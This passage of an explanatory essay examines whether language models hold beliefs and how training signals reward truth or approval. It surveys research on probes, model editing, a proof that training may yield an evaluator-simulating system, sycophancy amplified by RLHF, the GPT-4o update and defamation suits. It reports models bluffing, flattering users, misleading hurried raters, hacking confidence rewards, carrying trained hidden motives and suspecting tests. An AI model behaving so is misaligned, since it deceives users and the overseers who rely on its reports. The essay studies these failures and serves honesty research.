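| What raters would approve | False, if the raters know better | True | True |

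The speaker matters because language models learn to continue text by many different people. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the view that a language model simulates many agents rather than being one agent with a single set of beliefs. On this view, beliefs belong only to the character the model is producing at the time. A probe might then classify "the Earth is flat" as true in a flat-Earther's essay and false in a textbook. RLHF may push a model toward a single outlook, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows how far it does so.

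In 2024, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes reading the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The models therefore still encoded the correct answer, not only the one they were going to give. The researchers trained these errors into the models deliberately, so the result may not carry over to characters that a model picks up from ordinary text.

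Approval is harder to separate from truth because experimenters have to know something that the raters do not. They can plant a bug that the raters will miss, as with the hundred programs, and confirm that the model can find it before testing the probe. If the probe still classifies "this program works" as true, it is probably tracking approval or some other cue.

Steering alone does not show whether a direction represents truth or popular opinion. If pushing the model's activity along a direction that represents popular opinion changed its answer about whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, that would show only that popular opinion influences the model's answers. A better test would ask the model both whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck and whether most people say it does. Altering a state that represents truth should change the first answer much more than the second.

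### Strength of belief from token probabilities

Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring how strongly a model believes something without a probe. They start from the probabilities the model gives to possible replies to the question "Is it the case that p?" The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because a model can also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". It can also decline to answer, which is neither agreement nor disagreement. They therefore define

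strength of belief in p = A / (A + D)

where A is the total probability of all replies that assent to p, and D is the total for all replies that dissent. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42, other forms of assent 0.06, "no" 0.10 and other forms of dissent 0.02. The remaining 0.40 goes to replies that do neither. Then A is 0.48, D is 0.12, and the strength of belief is 0.8. A simpler version that uses only "yes" and "no" gives 0.42 / 0.52, or about 0.81.

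They leave out comments such as "I am quite sure" so that they can check whether a model's stated confidence matches the strength of its belief. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express uncertainty in two ways. One model might give "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80% as the name of Beyoncé's latest album, while another might always write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Anyone who looked only at the probability of the album's name would wrongly think the second model was fully confident.

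The definition does not require a model to be coherent, so a model could have a strength of 0.6 for both a claim and its negation. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to explain what would be wrong with that. The model's total Brier penalty for the two statements would be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case, so the model could get closer to the truth without knowing anything more about the world. This is a criticism only if the model is supposed to be accurate, as they think models fine-tuned for truthfulness are.

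The measure applies to what a model reveals in its answers. Hofweber and colleagues say that it fails for a model that can lie, which may give "yes" a high probability while believing the opposite. A chatbot that had learned to repeat its raters' mistakes would also get a high score for those mistakes, whether it believed them or only sought approval. Token probabilities therefore need an independent check, such as a probe, when truth and approval differ.

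### Changing one fact

Beliefs normally affect one another. Someone who learns that a friend trained as an architect will probably change their mind about the friend's job. Hase and colleagues tested whether a language model made similar adjustments when they edited one of its facts.

One experiment trained a small, 83-million-parameter model on 204 million tokens of text about an invented world. The text described people and things taken from Wikidata, a public database, and included about 100,000 facts. Some properties depended on others. For example, where a person had studied made certain occupations more likely, and a sports player's position made certain sports more likely. The text also contained errors, so the best answer was often a matter of probability.

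For comparison, the researchers calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same text. If there are K possible schools for a person, this reasoner's probability for one of them is

(1 + mentions of that school) / (K + mentions of all the schools)

If three possible schools are mentioned four, one and zero times, the first has a probability of 5/8. An edit counts as extra evidence, equivalent in some tests to as many as 1,000 further mentions. That many mentions of the third school would raise its probability to over 99%. The reasoner then updates the person's likely occupation by averaging over the schools, weighted by their new probabilities.

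The researchers edited the model by training it briefly to give a new answer to one prompt. In one case they changed the school of Grace Stone Coates. In the invented world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model gave the new school but did not update her occupation.

| Share of answers matching the ideal reasoner | Before the edit | After the edit |
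|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| The same kind of dependent fact about another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 |

These figures are for edits that should have changed the dependent fact. The drop to 0.01 means that the model's answer almost never changed to the new correct one, not that the model forgot nearly everything about the person. The model also failed on a very simple logical consequence, since its probabilities for a sentence and for the same sentence followed by "is true" were further apart after the edit than before.

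Such an edit changes a model from outside, without giving it a reason to revise its beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the edited model has not gone through a rational process, though its resulting beliefs should still be consistent if it is supposed to be truthful. Hase and colleagues add that nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to revise its beliefs after an edit, since its training texts and ratings are fixed. The same model might have handled the new school better if the information had been in a prompt. The experiment is strong evidence that this way of editing parameters doesn't work like learning a fact, but weaker evidence that the model had no beliefs beforehand.

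### A limit on training for honesty

If a model has beliefs, developers want it to report them, including beliefs about things the developers cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from June 2026, proves a limit on training meant to ensure this. In one example, a system receives weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. The reports do not mention sunshine and the developers did not see whether the sun was out, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether it was.

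The paper represents a system's beliefs as a causal model, which describes how the parts of the world affect one another and how likely each outcome is. An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the system's own model. So a referee who overrules his linesmen's correct call because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes is honest but mistaken.

The paper's first result is that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information will have true best guesses, so its answers will be honest exactly when they are true. Rewarding truth would then also reward honesty. But rewards come from an evaluator with limited knowledge. The paper contrasts an honest system with an "evaluation simulator", a version of Christiano and colleagues' human simulator in which the evaluator need not be a person.

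Two theorems describe when training can produce the simulator. Under the first, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every fully capable system is a simulator and not honest. A fully capable system earns as much expected reward as possible under any change to the environment, so it must match the evaluator's mistakes, as with the hundred programs. In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest system and a simulator then earn the same reward throughout training, so a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce either one.

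The theorems assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of those variables, and that the system is not mistaken about its own observations. The theorem about learnable mistakes is also limited to environments in which answers affect the reward directly and not by changing the world, and it holds for almost all of these. A real model may have concepts that do not match human ones at all, which would make it difficult even to define an honest answer.

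The second theorem shows that training cannot guarantee an honest system, though it may still produce one. The theorem does not give the probability that training will produce a simulator. Real training methods also favour some policies over others that earn the same reward. They might favour honesty if reporting a belief is simpler than predicting a rater, but they might equally favour the simulator, and the theorem does not help to decide which. It also does not cover methods that reward a system for its internal activity as well as its behaviour, which the paper recommends for further research.

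Looking inside a model can run into the same problem, because people also supply the labels for a truth probe, and they can label only what they can check. A probe that detects truth and a probe that detects what evaluators would accept may both fit every label, then give different results on a bug that no evaluator can find.

### Translating activity into text

A newer method doesn't need true-or-false labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They trained one copy of a model to turn a piece of its internal activity into a written explanation, and another copy to rebuild the activity from the explanation alone. Both copies were trained to bring the rebuilt activity closer to the original. The pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in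 the activity.

In one example, the researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. The explanation of Claude's activity at the end of the first line suggested that it was already planning to end the next one with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activity and steered the model along the difference between them. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", but the steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. In another experiment, they used an edited explanation to change which responses the model treated as likely to earn a reward. So at least some models seem to contain states about what will be rewarded, and such states could make a truth probe misleading.

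The translator is itself a learned policy, rewarded when the other copy can rebuild the activity from its text, whether or not the text is true. A false detail may work well for this, and the explanations do contain made-up details. For example, when a text refers to a dynasty, the explanation may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

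Readers can check an invented king against the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the model believes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour where the model never mentioned such a suspicion, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test scenarios more realistic, these signs became less common. The explanations therefore vary with the situation much as real suspicions would, though this can't confirm any single explanation.

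The method also helped automated investigators find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude. The motive was behind a range of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An investigator that could read the explanations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for investigators using other tools. None of these investigators had access to the training data that had created the motive.

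*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the position of Anthropic's interpretability team on December 3, 2026. The team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms and was turning to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translation into text was proving practical enough to use in monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team did not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

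A monitor can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone investigates its warnings. Showing that a model holds a particular false belief requires more precision, because an error in translating the model's internal states can look exactly like an error by the model.

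## Training experiments in which truth and reward diverge

Besides probing a finished model for states that track truth, researchers can train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often each copy answers truthfully. Because the copies start out identical, a difference that persists across repeated runs must come from the rewards. The most useful experiments include questions on which a false answer can earn more reward than a true one.

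### Verdicts that no test can confirm

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) designed a reward around the fact that a test can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. They asked two small code models whether short Python functions worked. A model that answered "buggy" also had to supply an input, and it earned r points only if the function failed on that input. The answer "correct" earned b points without any check, even when the function had a bug.

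Suppose the model's inputs expose the bug with probability p, and an honest attempt earns a reward of r only when they do. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns a guaranteed b. Training should preserve honesty when pr is greater than b. If p is 0.75 and r is 1, for example, b would have to be less than 0.75. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and a mathematics task in which the guaranteed reward went to "I don't know". When an attempt was worth more than the guaranteed reward at the start of training, no run ended with the model nearly always taking the guaranteed reward. Most runs did end that way when an attempt was worth much less.

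When honest attempts and bluffs earned nearly equal reward, the outcome depended on whether improving at the task increased the reward. In one comparison on logic puzzles, an honest attempt initially earned 95% as much as a bluff. In four runs, a checker rewarded only valid attempts. In another four, attempts were rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate, so improvement did not increase the reward. The model's attempts improved with the checker, and honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85%. Honesty collapsed in all four runs with random rewards.

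Increasing the reward for the honest verdict eventually did harm. When an attempt earned three times the reward of a bluff, the code models caught more bugs but also began to report bugs that weren't there. By the end, they accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before this training.

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the logic puzzles, which ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A probe they had fitted before the reward training still scored statements that followed above ones that didn't 92% to 99% of the time. They conclude that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it. However, all the scores for statements that didn't follow had risen, and with its original cutoff the probe classified 55% to 98% of these statements as following, just as the models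 now answered. The models clearly still distinguished the two kinds of statement, but it is less clear that they still represented their false answers as false.

### Rewards that favour agreement

Preference training can reward falsehood even when no one explicitly assigns a reward to it. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a model can get a higher reward for endorsing a user's mistake than for correcting it. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy.

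Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes sycophancy worse. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), where β is, as before, the weight on staying close to the original model, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With β at 1, agreement rises to 40%. With β at 0.5, which makes the score count for more, it rises to 65%. If the model never agreed with the false belief before training, agreement would stay at 0%, because training only multiplies the original probabilities.

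Shapira and his co-authors measured how often public reward models favor responses that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

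The researchers had instructed the model to agree or disagree, so these responses might not resemble what a model would write unprompted. They partly addressed this concern by letting another model respond freely, drawing several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As they drew more responses, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and fell on the others. The same procedure can therefore make a model's answers more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

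Their work explains an older and more mixed finding. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) selected responses using the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Stronger selection increased some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating users' mistakes, but not others. According to Shapira and colleagues, the 2023 study also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

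Shapira and his co-authors propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. But the penalty requires a detector that can identify false beliefs and the responses that endorse them, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

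### Wrong answers that convince people

A reward model might have flaws that any human would notice, so *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on such rewards also fools people. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers knew the right answers, but the training signals only approximated human judgement. For the passages, the reward came from a model trained either on people's ratings of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

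The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

| Training signal | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
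| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved correctness in any of the three cases, but the models became better at presenting wrong answers. They invented more plausible evidence and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the original model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on the original model's programs.

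For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct. Those models were right more often and misled people far less when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed signal caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But evaluators had only three or ten minutes, and one with a whole day might catch many of these errors. A developer who uses hurried ratings both to train a model and to measure its progress would see approval rise and might think the model had improved.

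### When claims come apart from confidence

A false claim may be an honest mistake, so an error count can't show whether a model has stopped caring what is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare a model's claims with its own confidence instead. For each statement they ask a multiple-choice question and record the probability that the model gives to the statement being true. They separately record whether the model claims in its response to the user that the statement is true. Their bullshit index is

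1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the model's average confidence in the statements it claims are true, and M₀ is its average confidence in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all its confidence levels, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Because r is a correlation, the index is 0 when claims follow confidence perfectly and 1 when claims and confidence are unrelated.

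Suppose a shopping assistant has a confidence of 0.9 in five statements about products and 0.1 in five others. If it affirms only the first five, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also affirms three of the doubtful ones to please a customer, M₁ falls to 0.6 and M₀ stays at 0.1. With σ at 0.4 and q at 0.8, r is 0.5 and the index is 0.5. A perfect liar, which would affirm all five doubtful statements and none of the others, would have an r of −1 rather than 1, but its index would also be 0, in line with Frankfurt's contrast between liars and bullshitters.

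Liang and colleagues tested two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded shoppers' immediate satisfaction. In the results reported for Llama-3-8b, the assistant could see a product's features, but the customer could see only its price. When the assistant's information showed that the product lacked what the customer wanted, it claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When its information left the matter open, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The bullshit index rose by 0.285. The models' multiple-choice answers suggested that training had made them less likely to report what they had seen, without making them much more confused about the products.

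The index treats multiple-choice probabilities as the model's beliefs, which is doubtful if the model may adapt those answers as well. It also doesn't measure whether those beliefs are true, so a model that faithfully reports confident false beliefs gets a perfect score. And it can miss claims that are true but misleading, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns with no mention of the risk. Rewarding true sentences would do little to discourage such claims, which became much more common after training. Their estimated harm to customers' decisions also nearly doubled.

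### Why guessing pays

A reward can encourage false answers even when it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Pre-training accounts for part of the problem. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for telling the right date from the alternatives if it saw that date once or never in training. Extending an earlier result on facts of this kind, Kalai and his co-authors conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text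 very badly.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

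They suggest choosing a threshold t, telling the model what it is, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points and the expected score is 4p − 3. The paper gives this penalty as 2, which does not match its formula. The expected score is 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure and −0.2 for one that is 70% sure. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would, on average, gain 60 points by answering them all under ordinary scoring and lose 60 under this rule.

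A model may not abstain even when the rule makes abstaining worthwhile. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 short questions. It used an equivalent rule, in which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns none. At a threshold of t = 0.75, every version scored lower than it would have by abstaining on every question.

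Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Average abstention at the same threshold rose from 20% to 91%, but the models were responding to the wording rather than the penalty for an error. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points instead of raising it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, so not knowing their own reliability can't fully explain their behavior.

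Larger models do somewhat better. Moon describes a 2026 case study in which four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 they too would have scored higher by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more when its confidence was lower. But it gave confidence too little weight, so a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold. These tests measured what models do when a prompt states the rule. Training on such a rule might have a different effect.

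### Rewards for right answers and accurate confidence

The most direct way to make a training signal depend on truth is to reward only answers that pass a check, such as matching a known solution. This improves accuracy on the questions the check covers, but it brings back the incentive to guess. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards made models more accurate, including on new tasks, but also made them stop abstaining entirely.

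Giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can instead teach a model to abstain too often. The training method compares several responses to the same question. On a hard question, these may include only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores highest. Once every response is an abstention, they all score the same, which leaves the model nothing to learn from, and it stops improving. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with moderate rewards for "I don't know", which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

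Another approach lets the model answer every question and scores its stated confidence. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn the best possible score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this loophole confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

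Adding a point for a right answer can close the loophole. The reward becomes

x − k(c − x)²

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence, and k is the weight on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. A model with probability p of being right does best to state c = p and then expects p − kp(1 − p). If k is 1, this equals p², so a likelier answer always earns more. If k is 3, a model with a 60% chance expects to lose 0.12 points by trying, while a deliberate error with zero confidence costs nothing. It would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its chance was below two-thirds. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards of this general kind are safe, and they found models exploiting unsafe ones on ordinary datasets.

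Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had introduced the safe version with k equal to 1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs so that the model should be unsure. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. In the table, calibration error is the average gap, among answers given with similar confidence, between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

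| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding right answers alone made the model much more accurate on the trained task but worse calibrated elsewhere. The combined reward kept almost all of the accuracy and nearly removed the calibration error on the trained task. About half of the original error remained on other tasks, and the model could still be highly confident in two contradictory answers. When a model rewarded only for right answers was told to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.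 *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

The gains therefore extended to questions outside the training set, but the researchers had an answer key for those too. They could not measure calibration this way on questions without checkable answers. A model might also state its confidence accurately on such questions, or it might have learned only how often answer keys agree with it. The transfer can fail even on answerable questions. When Moon adjusted the confidence of open models using one trivia set and applied a 0.75 threshold to another, the result was worse than telling the models they could abstain.

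### A separate reward for owning up

Confidence scores indicate how far to trust an answer, but not whether the model broke a rule or took a shortcut. In 2025 OpenAI tested a separate reward for admitting such behavior. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, a version of GPT-5 first answers the user and then writes a report that lists its instructions and assesses whether it followed them. A grader scores the report only for honesty and separately from the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

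ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks, with a confession step added 25% of the time. *Split Personality Training* (2026) says that the resulting confessions missed little misbehaviour in tests. It also warns that training the same parameters for both tasks and confessions could hurt task performance, and proposes a separate set of parameters that is active only while the model writes its report.

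Rewarding confessions separately from answers has a clear advantage over using a single reward, because usefulness and honesty no longer compete. But the answer itself may remain false, so someone has to read the confession and act on it. A model also can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed, and the grader must be able to recognise an honest confession. OpenAI used stress tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, where graders have a good idea of what to look for. If graders always missed some kind of shortcut, training could produce another evaluation simulator, a model that confesses only to what graders would find.

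Some evidence suggests that honesty learned on easy cases can spread to others. *Split Personality Training* reports that another group trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then became more willing to admit hidden objectives that researchers had given them. This kind of transfer matters for questions whose answers can't be checked, but the researchers could confirm it only because they had chosen the objectives.

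### From a disposition to a standard

Each of these experiments changed what a model was disposed to do. A reward for correct answers can make outputs more truth-responsive within the subjects it covers, and a reward for approval can make them less so. But higher accuracy doesn't show that a model holds itself to a standard of truth. A person who does so treats a false statement as a fault, and corrects it for that reason, even when nobody will penalise it.

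The dispositions instilled in these experiments break easily, which is some evidence that the training does not make models answer to truth. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. The model did not follow new thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. Training on four thresholds instead of two made it answer less often as the threshold rose, but it still often departed from the rule it had learned. Bottman and Oblomkov produced either honesty or bluffing in the same starting model by changing the reward for each verdict.

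That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Retraining changes a model's parameters, so it is more like altering a person's brain than offering them a bribe. A person who stopped being honest after such an alteration may have been sincerely honest before it. A fairer test would leave the parameters fixed, show the model that one of its earlier claims was false, give it a reason in the prompt to stand by the claim, and see whether it withdrew the claim without being asked.

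Confessions come closest to such a test, because a confessing model assesses its own conduct. But it does so when a prompt asks for a report, and after training that rewarded such reports. This history of reward does not make a confession insincere, since people also learn to own up partly because others praise them for it. If a model also corrected the errors it found in its answers, that would be stronger evidence that it answers to truth.

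## Deployed systems and the people who judge their statements

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, a company that updates a public chatbot usually changes several things at once, so it is harder to tell why the model's behaviour changed. But deployment involves people who rarely feature in experiments, such as users who act on a false answer and judges who have to decide who was at fault.

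### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

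By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem with its model. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses on criteria including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

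Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial measured approval, which the new signal also rewarded, so it could hardly have revealed the problem.

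The episode is consistent with the laboratory studies of sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence than they are about the cause. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update combined changes to feedback, memory and training data. Much of the bad behaviour also had little to do with truth; for example, an affirmation that celebrates hunger is dangerous even if it states nothing false.

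*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI as calling the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". A disingenuous person says things they don't think, so the word suggests that the model had a different opinion and withheld it. OpenAI didn't need to establish that before withdrawing the update, because the replies were unacceptable either way.

### Written rules and weighted scores

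The update also broke OpenAI's own Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave and tells them not to be sycophantic. Under the Spec, the facts in an answer to an objective question should stay the same however the user phrases the question. Testers can check this by asking a question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached. A model that gave the same false answer both times would pass, so the test detects deference to the user but not error in general.

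Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes honesty in terms of belief. It asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, to express no more or less confidence than it has, and to avoid even white lies. It also tells Claude not to mislead people with statements that are technically true. Role-play and persuasive essays that a user requests don't count as lies, because they aren't sincere assertions.

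Claude can follow the rule about sincere assertion as written only if it has beliefs, though it could produce accurate answers without them. Even if it has beliefs, Anthropic can't score an answer directly against them.

A written rule against flattering falsehoods applies however much the user enjoys them, but when developers build a training signal by adding several scores together, enough enjoyment can outweigh an error. Suppose a correction earns 1 point for being correct and 0.3 for pleasing the user, while a flattering falsehood earns 0 and 0.9. If w is the weight on pleasing the user, the correction scores 1 + 0.3w and the falsehood scores 0.9w, so the correction scores higher as long as w is below about 1.7. Grading errors lower that limit. If the grader misses the falsehood 80% of the time and gives it the point for correctness, the falsehood averages 0.8 + 0.9w, and the correction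 scores higher only if w is below about 0.33.

Developers can turn a written rule into a training signal by scoring responses for how well they follow it, and OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things it considers. The model then learns from those scores, including the mistaken ones. Publishing the rule also lets outsiders use it to criticise the developer, even when its model scores well.

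### Fault in American courts

Courts have had to decide who is responsible when a chatbot makes a false accusation. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary included a made-up claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

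In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) quotes the court's reasons for holding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating facts. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit he asked about was more recent than the version of ChatGPT he was using. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation in the output was false.

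Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that releasing a system known to invent things was negligent, but the court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had worked hard to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. He also admitted that he suffered no actual damages.

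Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that any one of these grounds would have defeated the claim. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to provide much guidance. The first ground depends heavily on the reader, since the same sentence might have been defamatory if ChatGPT had shown it to someone who trusted it. Tedone doubts that warnings will matter as much once people routinely rely on chatbots at work.

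In a later case that has gone further, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but dropped that case.

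In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google had assumed for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether such a claim is viable. She distinguished the Walters case because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including about the warnings. She also noted that Delaware law does not require anyone to have believed the false statement.

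Starbuck will have to prove actual malice. Under the precedents Adams applied, that means showing that the individuals responsible for a publication knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 outputs appeared. If the notices identified the false statements and reached employees who could have stopped them, and those employees did nothing, that would be evidence of malice. Whether Google's model itself represented the statements as false is irrelevant to this test.

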